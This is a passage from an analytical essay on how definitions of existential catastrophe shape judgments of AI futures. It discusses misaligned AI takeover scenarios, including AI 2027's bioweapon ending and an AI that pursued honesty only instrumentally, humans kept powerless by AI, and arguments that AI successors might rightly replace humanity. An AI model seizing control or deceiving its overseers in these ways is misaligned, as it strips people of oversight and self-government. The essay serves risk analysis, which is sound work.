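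Other evidence points the other way. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still has concerns about AI safety. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he said in December he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop. His post doesn't settle the matter, because a boot loader does its job whether or not it is deleted afterwards.

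### Reasons to care especially about humans

Greaves's reasons for thinking humans special could favor AI systems over us if those systems have more of the same properties, a possibility the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explores in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If humans matter more than other animals because we have richer pleasures and pains, a machine capable of far greater happiness might matter more than we do. So might a machine that reasons far better than we do, if the ability to reason is what gives a being moral standing. Avoiding this conclusion requires a reason to value humans that doesn't depend on our having more of some property than other beings do.

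Loyalty might be a reason to think that flourishing successors wouldn't make up for a diminished humanity. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a happier child, even if they believed that she matters no more than other children. Many people may feel something similar about humanity. Bostrom suggests that we may have a duty to preserve what our ancestors left us and pass it on to later generations. AI systems could inherit our science and music, so loyalty to a culture might permit a successor world, but loyalty to people would not.

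The usual objection is that preferring our own species resembles preferring our own race. The objection has some force if the preference leads us to mistreat conscious machines. But refusing to give way to someone is different from mistreating them, and a people can defend its home without believing that its neighbours' lives are worth less.

Loyalty may affect what we should do without changing how good the outcome is from an impartial point of view. In that case, Greaves could agree that we should resist the AI systems and still deny that their success would be an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition leaves more room for loyalty, because they use "value" to cover whatever we care about. Suppose someone cares $k$ times as much about a human life as about an equally good AI life. If the 50 in the example comes entirely from human lives, the successor world is an existential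 catastrophe for this person when

$$\frac{80c}{k} < 25$$

If the AI systems are certainly conscious, the successor world falls below the threshold only when $k$ is greater than 3.2. But moderate doubt about their consciousness and moderate loyalty to humans can together have the same effect. With a 60% chance of consciousness and human lives counting double, the successor world is worth 24, just below the threshold.

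Bostrom's argument for keeping our options open also applies to the choice of who succeeds us, so even someone with no special loyalty to humans has a reason to delay handing control to successors. People who kept control while they studied machine consciousness could still step aside later, but stepping aside first would be hard to undo.

The people alive at the time also have a claim against being replaced, however much their successors flourish. They have plans and families, and most of them have never agreed to step aside. Their claim explains why replacing them by force would be a terrible wrong, but it weakens if the change is slow and voluntary. If humans chose to have fewer children over several centuries while AI systems flourished beside them, nobody would have been pushed out. The case against that future would have to rest on loyalty to humanity or on doubts about whether the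 AI systems are conscious.

### The complaint that Bostrom is un-transhumanist

The sociologist Steve Fuller questions whether humans and AI systems are separate groups. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". According to Fuller, Bostrom treats radical change only as a threat, when it may also be an opportunity, and separates humans from machines so sharply that he leaves no room for cyborgs. Fuller thinks that being human is only contingently tied to the body of Homo sapiens, and that a human mind might be better off outside that body.

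Fuller says that Bostrom refuses to consider this last possibility, but the charge doesn't fit Bostrom's definition of humanity, which doesn't mention bodies. Bostrom also wrote an essay called "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes a passage in which he asks readers to imagine that they have just turned 170, feel stronger than ever and have invented new forms of art. His worry about superintelligence concerns its goals. In the example Fuller mentions, an AI destroys humanity while turning the planet into paper clips. A transhumanist can see nothing worth having in that future and still welcome minds without human bodies.

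Fuller's point about hindsight is better. He says that success in the face of such a risk is largely a matter of whether people, perhaps in the next generation, have changed their values enough to see the result as positive. He admits that those who died in the transition, or whose values formed before it, might not agree. But if the survivors' approval is enough, almost any transformation can count as a success, as long as it also changes the values of the people who judge it.

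### Descendants altered until little remains

Having human ancestors doesn't guarantee that a descendant will have anything we value. Suppose that parents in each generation alter their children slightly, perhaps to make them calmer or more productive, and that each generation's lives keep 99% of the value of the previous generation's. After 500 generations, less than 1% is left:

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

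Suppose each generation alters its children slightly, for 500 generations. Nobody dies early, and everyone has human parents. If the alterations made lives worse, the result might not be an existential catastrophe under the narrow definition that counts only extinction, but it would be under Bostrom's if no one could reverse it. If each alteration instead made lives 1% better, they would be about 145 times as valuable by the end. It would be strange to call that a catastrophe just because the last generation could no longer have children with us.

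Uploading minds to computers could change humanity much faster. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we would be the first species "to design our own descendants". He thought we could either fade away after creating digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it. The article argues that software minds, without bodies and able to share memories, would be so different from us that we would classify them as a new species. They might be a new species, but Bostrom cares much more about whether they have experiences. If they don't, people could willingly upload themselves one by one until nobody was left who could enjoy anything.

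Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that critics who focus on newly built successors overlook the people who want transformed humans to take over. Torres regards advocates of either kind of successor as favouring the extinction of our species. Some advocates hope that ordinary humans would live alongside their enhanced descendants, but Torres finds this implausible because the descendants would have no use for humans who took up valuable resources. This assumes that the descendants would keep only what was useful to them, and people don't always treat animals or elderly relatives that way. Still, the humans would rely on their descendants' goodwill, much as the people in kept humanity rely on the AI systems.

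### The creatures in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and an AI system with misaligned goals gains control while people enjoy a luxurious basic income and cures for most diseases. Their situation briefly resembles kept humanity, until they get in the way of the AI's factories. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival.

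In *AI 2027*, Earth in 2035 has "bioengineered human-like creatures", which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like an office all day, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. According to a note in the scenario, the AI's goals roughly amount to doing impressive research and gaining knowledge, resources and power. The AI had pursued honesty and harmlessness only as means to other ends. The creatures exist because their approval satisfies some of its drives.

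The definitions disagree about whether humanity has survived.

| Definition | Has humanity survived? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species | Only if the creatures belong to our species | Yes, unless they do |
| Extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Yes, if the AI systems are sentient or the creatures are intelligent enough | Not if either condition holds |
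| Bostrom's | Yes, because the AI systems are intelligent | Only if the future is badly flawed |
| Ord's | Probably not, because the AI systems don't seem to respond to moral reasons | Probably |
| Loss of expected value | The definition doesn't ask | Depends mostly on whether the AI systems' lives go well |
| Loss of human control | It makes no difference, since the creatures control nothing | Yes |

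The first row is uncertain because corgis and wolves can interbreed, and many biologists classify dogs as a kind of wolf. If we take the comparison literally, the creatures might be Homo sapiens, and an AI murdering almost everyone on Earth would not count as a catastrophe under the narrowest definition. In the second row, if the AI systems feel nothing, whether intelligent, sentient life has gone extinct could depend on how clever the creatures are. Neither result has much to do with why the ending is so horrible.

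A footnote about the brain scans says that "arguably" only a few people died, which would be true if a stored copy of a brain is enough for a person to survive. But a copy that nobody runs has no experiences, and only the AI can decide whether to run it. If there were a 1% chance that the AI would revive everyone and give them back their future, an expected-value definition would treat the scans much like the small chance of escape from the dictatorship. The scenario calls the scans and genomes the "sole surviving artifacts" of an earlier era, and it ends with a glorious future for Earth-born civilisation, "but not with us". The creatures evidently don't count as humanity in the scenario. Bostrom could agree that they aren't "us" and still count the civilisation as humanity.

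## How surveys, forecasts and official texts word the danger

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, respondents give a single probability for human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A forecaster who expected something like the grim ending of *AI 2027*, but was unsure whether it counted as extinction, could answer without deciding. Other surveys and forecasts use different wordings, yet people often compare the results as though everyone had answered the same question.

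### What AI researchers were estimating

AI Impacts, a research project, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues took part. Some of them received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or deadline they gave.

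| Cause in the question | Deadline | 2022 result | 2023 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

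In both years, the median probability was twice as high for the question about inability to control AI as for the question about AI advances. It should have been lower, because the question about control is more specific. Any catastrophe that results from people's inability to control advanced AI also results from AI advances.

No one contradicted themselves, since nobody saw more than one version. But chance is not a good explanation for the difference either. From the spread of the 2023 answers we can work out the standard error, which is roughly how far apart chance alone would usually put the two means:

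$$\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321} + \frac{26^2}{661}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The actual gap was 3.2 points, so the wording probably mattered, likely because a catastrophe is easier to imagine when the question mentions how it could happen.

A doubled median can still reflect changed answers from only a few respondents in every hundred. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them give 10% or more. In 2023, the share who gave 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51% across these three questions.

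This should make us cautious about the latest round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the figures are more than eighteen months old. About a tenth of the researchers it invited replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for the broad question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Worry among these researchers had probably grown a little, not doubled. The figures also probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less at these venues than they used to.

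None of this shows how much of the 10% is for extinction. One respondent might count a kept humanity because its people have lost all power for good, while another might exclude it because she thinks "severe" implies suffering.

In the 2023 survey, researchers also had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of a disempowerment that they wouldn't call extremely bad. But people may give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes, so the difference is only weak evidence of this.

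Framing can have much larger effects than these. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

Other researchers have reused the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% before a Harvard event on AI risk, but people had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10%, the same as in the latest survey of humans. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models had probably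 learned from published polls.

### Counting bodies and dollars

Forecasters can avoid arguing about "severe" if they agree on a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, did this in a tournament from June to October 2022. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, among the participants. They made forecasts about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

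*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives median estimates of 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters for a catastrophe caused by AI, and 3% and 0.4% for extinction caused by AI. Each group thought a catastrophe was four or five times as likely as extinction. Both kinds of estimate are about AI killing people, so quoting the 12% next to the 3% without the definitions would suggest a disagreement where there was none.

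In a later study of why people disagree about AI risk, the institute counted both extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes. A collapse qualified if, for at least a million years, the human population stayed below one million or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion. No one will be able to check such a forecast, but the thresholds give both sides the same outcome to argue about.

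| Outcome | Fewer than 5,000 people | 10% of people die within five years | Collapse thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept humanity | No | Only if the takeover kills that many | No |
| Human-run plateau | No | No | No |
| Locked-in dictatorship | No | Only if the regime kills that many | Only in extreme poverty |
| Small free share | No | Only if the AI systems kill that many first | No |
| Successor world | If almost no humans remain | Depends on how the humans disappear | If fewer than a million humans remain |

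Kept humanity has a billion people, a thousand times the population threshold. To fall below the output threshold of $1 trillion, they would have to live on less than $1,000 a year each, which is too little to live comfortably. However, economic output mostly measures what people buy and sell. If AI systems gave people free food and housing, and no one counted what the systems produced for themselves, recorded output might fall below the threshold, and kept humanity would count as an existential catastrophe only because of how output is measured.

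Whether the 10% threshold is met depends on how the population shrinks. The world has more than eight billion people, and kept humanity has about one billion. If AI systems killed the other seven billion or more in a war, the threshold would be met many times over. It would never be met if the population fell because people had fewer children for two centuries, even though their descendants would live in the same reserve under the same rulers. The institute was still using a 10% threshold in spring 2026, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr relayed.

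Other experts use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, about one person in eight thousand, or a loss of $100 billion. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. A bloodless takeover would qualify under that criterion, though the study's other thresholds are far below the end of humanity's future.

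### One forecaster, three probabilities

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate figures in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out:

- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years

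If a journalist asked Christiano for his probability of doom, any of these figures could be an honest answer. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% includes all takeovers, these other deaths, and 15% for futures that go wrong in some other way. Most people are still alive after ten years in 26 of those 46 percentage points, so a figure for mass death omits more than half of what Christiano would call a ruined future. He treats all these numbers as rough guesses.

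What happens to people after a takeover is a separate forecast. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that extinction would follow about 25% of the time. In the other 75%, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because an AI system would give up very little by sparing people. Expanding its industry as fast as possible might destroy the conditions that humans need, but sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the system could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare them, either because it cared a little or because someone else would trade with it for human lives. The survivors might not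 live comfortably, since the AI might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

Someone who accepted Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover and Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction if one happens would put extinction by takeover at 5.5% and a takeover with survivors at 16.5%, three times as much. Greenblatt doesn't think the split should affect people's priorities much, since the survivors would be powerless and the long-run future would probably be much worse either way. But the difference between 5.5% and 22% would matter a lot to a reader who cares only about extinction.

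Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a speculative topic, and others disagree with his views. One commenter put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks relatively few deaths or outright extinction are more likely than outcomes in between, partly because humans would fight back.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their consent into someone extremely different, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. He counts people who willingly move their minds to computers as alive. By his definition, a population could therefore be extinct even if its members were still biologically alive.

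### What the public heard in September 2026

After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, several of his peers gave estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which a reader could take to mean by 2030.

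*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three men were talking about extinction, but their figures aren't directly comparable. If Williams thought regulation or a slowdown was fairly likely, his overall figure could be below Irving's.

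*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but Christiano's comment is about loss of control, which fits a takeover that people survive. He had considered such a takeover roughly as likely as one that kills most people.

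*P(doom)* is shorthand for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The article lists Elon Musk's 20% beside the 10–25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for a "catastrophic outcome". A reader can't tell from these similar figures whether the two men are worried about the same thing.

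Ordinary people seem to distinguish between AI destroying humanity and humans losing control of AI when pollsters ask about both. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least one respondent in ten must therefore have thought the second outcome at least somewhat likely but not the first. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports both figures but mentions only extinction in its title.

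### Statements, reports and laws

The best-known public warning covers only extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and more than 350 experts and public figures signed it. The statement does not cover kept humanity, so a signatory who feared that outcome would have had to say so separately.

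California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers much smaller harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A takeover that hurt no one might still qualify if AI systems seized nearly everything people owned, but the law would treat it as a loss of property rather than of human self-government. The law would not cover AI systems that acquired the same property through lawful purchases over fifty years, because there would be no single incident.

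The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, comes closer to covering a future in which AI systems keep humans alive but powerless. In its loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no easy way to regain it. No one has to die, so keeping people on a comfortable reserve would qualify if they had no way out. But a dictatorship would not qualify as long as the dictator controlled the AI systems, even if most people could never remove him. Axios reports that the 2026 edition finds today's systems incapable of causing such a loss of control.

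The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as a risk in its own right. This would cover AI systems that ran a kept humanity, even if they treated people kindly. It fits gradual disempowerment less well, because every company might still be able to switch off its own model.

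The October 2025 statement on superintelligence also covers this slower loss. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Their reasons included economic obsolescence, disempowerment, and the loss of freedom and control, as well as possible extinction. Someone sure that AI would keep everyone alive and comfortable could therefore still have signed.

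## How the definition changes which AI outcomes are acceptable

People who want to act on warnings like these need a rule for choosing between possible futures. The best-known rule is maxipok. Bostrom proposes that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argues from the size of the stakes. Even if humanity could never have more than the $10^{16}$ lives that Earth alone could support, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives:

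$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. A physical disaster that began in a distant galaxy might already be on its way to destroy us, so every action has extinction as its worst possible result. Maximin would then recommend whatever is best if extinction is imminent. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying, which he finds implausible.

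Under maxipok, any outcome that falls outside the definition of existential catastrophe is OK. Someone who combined the rule with a definition that counts only extinction would therefore have no reason to prefer a free, spacefaring civilisation to a humanity kept by AI. Maxipok also doesn't rank the outcomes that do count as existential catastrophes, so it gives us no reason to prefer one in which everyone lives in comfort to one in which everyone dies.

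### The five outcomes under four definitions

| Outcome | Extinction | Potential | Expected value | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept humanity | OK | Catastrophe if the AI systems waste the rest of the universe or, for Ord, if they don't respond to moral reasons | Catastrophe if it is worth much less than people could have expected before | Catastrophe |
| Human-run plateau | OK | Catastrophe, because humanity never reaches technological maturity | Catastrophe if people could have expected much more | OK, because humans can change everything except how far technology goes |
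| Locked-in dictatorship | OK | Catastrophe | Catastrophe unless an overthrow is fairly likely | Catastrophe if control means that most people have some share in it |
| Small free share | OK | Depends on how large the share is and what the AI systems do with the rest | Depends on the same two things | OK if the AI systems can't take the share away |
| Successor world | Catastrophe if no humans remain and "extinction" means the end of our species; OK if it means the end of intelligent, sentient life | Catastrophe if AI lives are far worse than they could have been or, for Ord, if the AI systems don't respond to moral reasons | Depends on how good AI lives are and how likely the systems are to be conscious | Catastrophe unless people knowingly chose it |

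The last column assumes that control matters in itself. Someone who values control only as a means to a good future should mostly follow the expected-value column.

Judging the two comfortable human futures by potential can lead to the opposite conclusions from judging them by control. If the AI systems flourish, kept humanity is acceptable under Bostrom's definition, but the human-run plateau is a catastrophe. Someone who values control in itself would reverse those judgments. Two advisers could therefore both tell a government to follow maxipok, yet each recommend avoiding the future the other would accept.

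### A safe reserve or a gamble

Suppose humanity must choose between two options. Option A guarantees kept humanity. For simplicity, assume that the AI systems in this option create nothing of value with the rest of the universe. Option B gives a 60% chance of a full future, in which people govern themselves and achieve most of what they could, and a 40% chance of extinction.

If only extinction counts, A is certain to be OK and B has a 60% chance of being OK, so A is the better choice under maxipok. A would still be the better choice if B's risk of extinction were one in a million.

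On the potential definition, A is a certain catastrophe, so maxipok recommends B. Here the rule is extreme in the other direction. It would recommend B even if B had a 1% chance of a full future and a 99% chance of extinction, because A has no chance of an OK outcome.

If we compare the options by expected value, the choice depends on how good life in the reserve is. If a full future is worth 100 and extinction 0, option B is worth 60. Someone who values the reserve at 1 should choose B, and someone who values it at 70 should choose A. They might agree about every fact and disagree only about how much the missing lives, achievements and freedoms matter.

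Following maxipok can also mean choosing an option with lower expected value, even if we define existential catastrophe by expected value. Suppose B will happen unless humanity chooses A, so the expected value at the start is 60, and an event counts as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys more than half of that value. Kept humanity is then a catastrophe only if it is worth less than 30.

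| Value of kept humanity | Maxipok recommends | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | B | B |
| Between 30 and 60 | A | B |
| Above 60 | A | A |

If kept humanity is worth 45, for example, that outcome counts as OK and is guaranteed. Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, therefore favors it over B, even though B is worth 15 more on average.

For someone who values control in itself, A is a certain catastrophe, so maxipok again recommends B. But people who care about freedom can still reject maxipok. Many prisoners would rather serve a life sentence than accept a 40% chance of execution and a 60% chance of release. They think captivity is terrible but death is worse. Once both count as catastrophes, maxipok treats them the same.

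Many people recoil from B, most likely because it would kill more than three billion people on average. In straw polls, MacAskill and Assadi found that people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They note that this might only show how strongly people want to avoid dying.

We can test this explanation by changing how the extinction happens. Suppose that if the gamble fails, everyone now alive lives a good life and dies of old age, but nobody has any more children. Someone who refused B before but accepts it now was mainly worried about the living. Someone who still refuses it may think that a billion comfortable people are good enough, or that nobody has the right to risk all later generations.

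Another reason for recoiling is that real choices never come with such clear guarantees. Nobody could know that the chance of a full future was 60%, or that the AI systems would never let people go. A kept population might have some chance of recovery, unlike an extinct one. But that isn't enough to change the mind of someone who thinks life in the reserve is worth 1, because the chance of full recovery would have to be about 60% before A was worth as much as B.

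### If an AI spares people because it costs so little

A misaligned AI might produce something like option A without any bargain. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI that was completely indifferent to us would kill us. It could burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove people who had just built one superintelligence, since they might build a rival. We still keep cows, but the number of horses fell dramatically after we invented the car. The remaining horses are there because some people like them, so our survival would depend on whether the AI liked us.

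Paul Christiano replied that an AI might spare humans even if it liked them only slightly, because he guessed that it could gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing them. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. AI systems at war with one another might seize resources people need to live. Weak systems might have to kill or threaten people to win. An AI might also have a goal unrelated to resources, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

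Soares conceded that humanity might get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", or perhaps a place in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about which was likelier, because he thought the answer mattered little compared with what happens to the cosmic endowment, the resources of the accessible universe. Soares is known for warning that AI will kill us, but by his standard humanity could survive and still lose almost everything he cares about.

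Someone in the discussion objected that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. The objector argued that claiming AI will almost certainly kill us could, if false, frighten people into supporting a cause they don't share, and that climate activists likewise shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares doubted that most people care mainly about themselves and their families, and thought they would realise on reflection that they don't. But he agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he means that humanity will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, an outcome he considered unlikely.

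Disagreements about which AI outcomes are acceptable can come from different definitions of existential catastrophe as well as different forecasts. Hearing that "AI will probably leave us alive" is reasonable grounds for relief if only extinction counts as catastrophe, but if permanent human diminishment also counts, it depends on what sort of survival the AI allows.

A comment on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research explains how a slight preference might lead to something like kept humanity. In its example, an AI loses one point for every person it kills, gains ten points for each star it gives to humans, and gains a thousand for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lower its score as much as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. But it would never give them a star, because using the star itself earns a hundred times as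 many points. People would get whatever they needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy, and nothing more. The commenter thought a preference of this kind had only about a 1% chance of emerging from training.

Greenblatt is more optimistic about survival. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that an AI that had taken over would have a slight motive to spare people and that this motive would be enough. The motive might not be enough if the AI was very impatient, or if several AI systems were racing and none could slow down without falling behind. An AI might also neglect such a minor priority. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable, which is the danger that a slight motive could prevent.

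Suppose, generously, that researchers found a way to ensure that any AI that took over would care enough to prevent all of that 15%. The chance of extinction after a takeover would then fall from 25% to about 10%. The table combines these figures with Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover. In the last two rows, a full future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and humanity gets the full future if there is no takeover. All survivors of a takeover live as kept humanity.

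| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction through a takeover | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Chance that a takeover ends human control | 22% | 22% |
| Chance that a takeover destroys humanity's potential, if the AI systems waste the rest | 22% | 22% |
| Expected loss if kept humanity is worth 1 | 21.84 | 21.80 |
| Expected loss if kept humanity is worth 70 | 10.45 | 8.14 |

Research into making the AI systems care would cut the chance of extinction by more than half but barely change the chance that humanity loses its potential. If humanity in comfortable captivity is worth 1, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would do about thirty times as much good as this research. If it is worth 70, the research would do nearly five times as much good as that reduction. An organisation with a limited budget would therefore have to decide how much comfortable captivity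 is worth before choosing which research to fund.

If Levin is right that a takeover that didn't wipe us out would probably kill relatively few people, the reserve might hold many more people than Greenblatt expects, but they wouldn't have any more say.

Rough historical comparisons also suggest that humans are more likely to lose control to AI than to go extinct. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects sets of events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might resemble. In the resulting starting estimates, the expected degree of AI control over the world is far greater than the chance of human extinction, and existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, falls between the two. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and it is hard to say which past events resemble an AI takeover.

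Sparing us would take few of an AI's resources, but that also leaves open how we would live. Soares described a confined humanity with primitive technology. Someone in the same discussion replied that an AI could avoid both restrictions with few extra resources, and that people might get advanced technology along with a small share of resources. The same person suggested that the AI would have enough resources to provide several superintelligent police officers for every human, who would also look after the human habitat and control its technology.

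Under the potential definition, a small share of this kind is hardly better than a reserve on Earth, since nearly all the universe goes elsewhere in both cases. For someone who values control, the police matter a great deal. People who govern themselves on a small share have kept what matters most to them, but if AI officers control their technology, they are living in a larger reserve. A negotiator who cared about control might therefore give up a hundred more galaxies to get rid of the police, while one who cared only about how much value the future contained might accept the police in exchange for a few more galaxies.

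### A category that may be too coarse

In a forum comment, MacAskill complained that the term "existential risk" "blurs together two quite different ways of affecting the future".

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi distinguish between making an existential catastrophe less likely and making the future better if no catastrophe happens. They compare each action $x$ with a baseline $b$, in which we waste the time or money. $P$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and $K$ is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The action's overall impact is

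$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

They call the first part of the sum the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. Following Maxipok means choosing actions by their existential impact alone.

In their Strong World Government case, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, forming it has an overall impact of

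$$(1 - 0.99) \times 100 + 1 \times (95 - 100) = 1 - 5 = -4$$

The world government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5. Someone following maxipok would choose it, even though it makes the future worse in expectation. It would improve the future only if the risk it removed were greater than 5%.

Whether the new government is acceptable depends on which losses count. A 5% loss is far from drastic, so the government is acceptable under the potential and expected-value definitions. It might not be acceptable under the control definition if its authority became permanent and most people had no share in it. Maxipok would then recommend keeping the 1% risk of extinction. This is the right answer in this case, but maxipok would give the same answer if the risk were 50%, because it always ranks a certain catastrophe as worse than a possible one.

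The same problem arises when people bargain with AI systems over resources. Suppose that the future's value depends only on how much of the accessible universe humans hold, that humanity's prospects are initially worth as much as a 50% share, and that an event must destroy more than half of this value to be an existential catastrophe. A share of 24% is then a catastrophe, while 26% is not. Someone following maxipok would fight hard for those two percentage points but see no gain in going from 1% to 20%, or from 30% to 90%, even though every percentage point is worth the same if value rises steadily with the share.

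Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that the terms encourage this kind of thinking. Bostrom introduced maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb, but Arepo thinks people now treat it as a principle without a rigorous defence of the change. If everyone came to believe that creating more happy people has no value, and so never left Earth, the standard terms would count this as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours adding up welfare across everyone who lives, but still objects to building that view into the vocabulary. On this argument, we should estimate how long civilisation will last separately from how well people will live.

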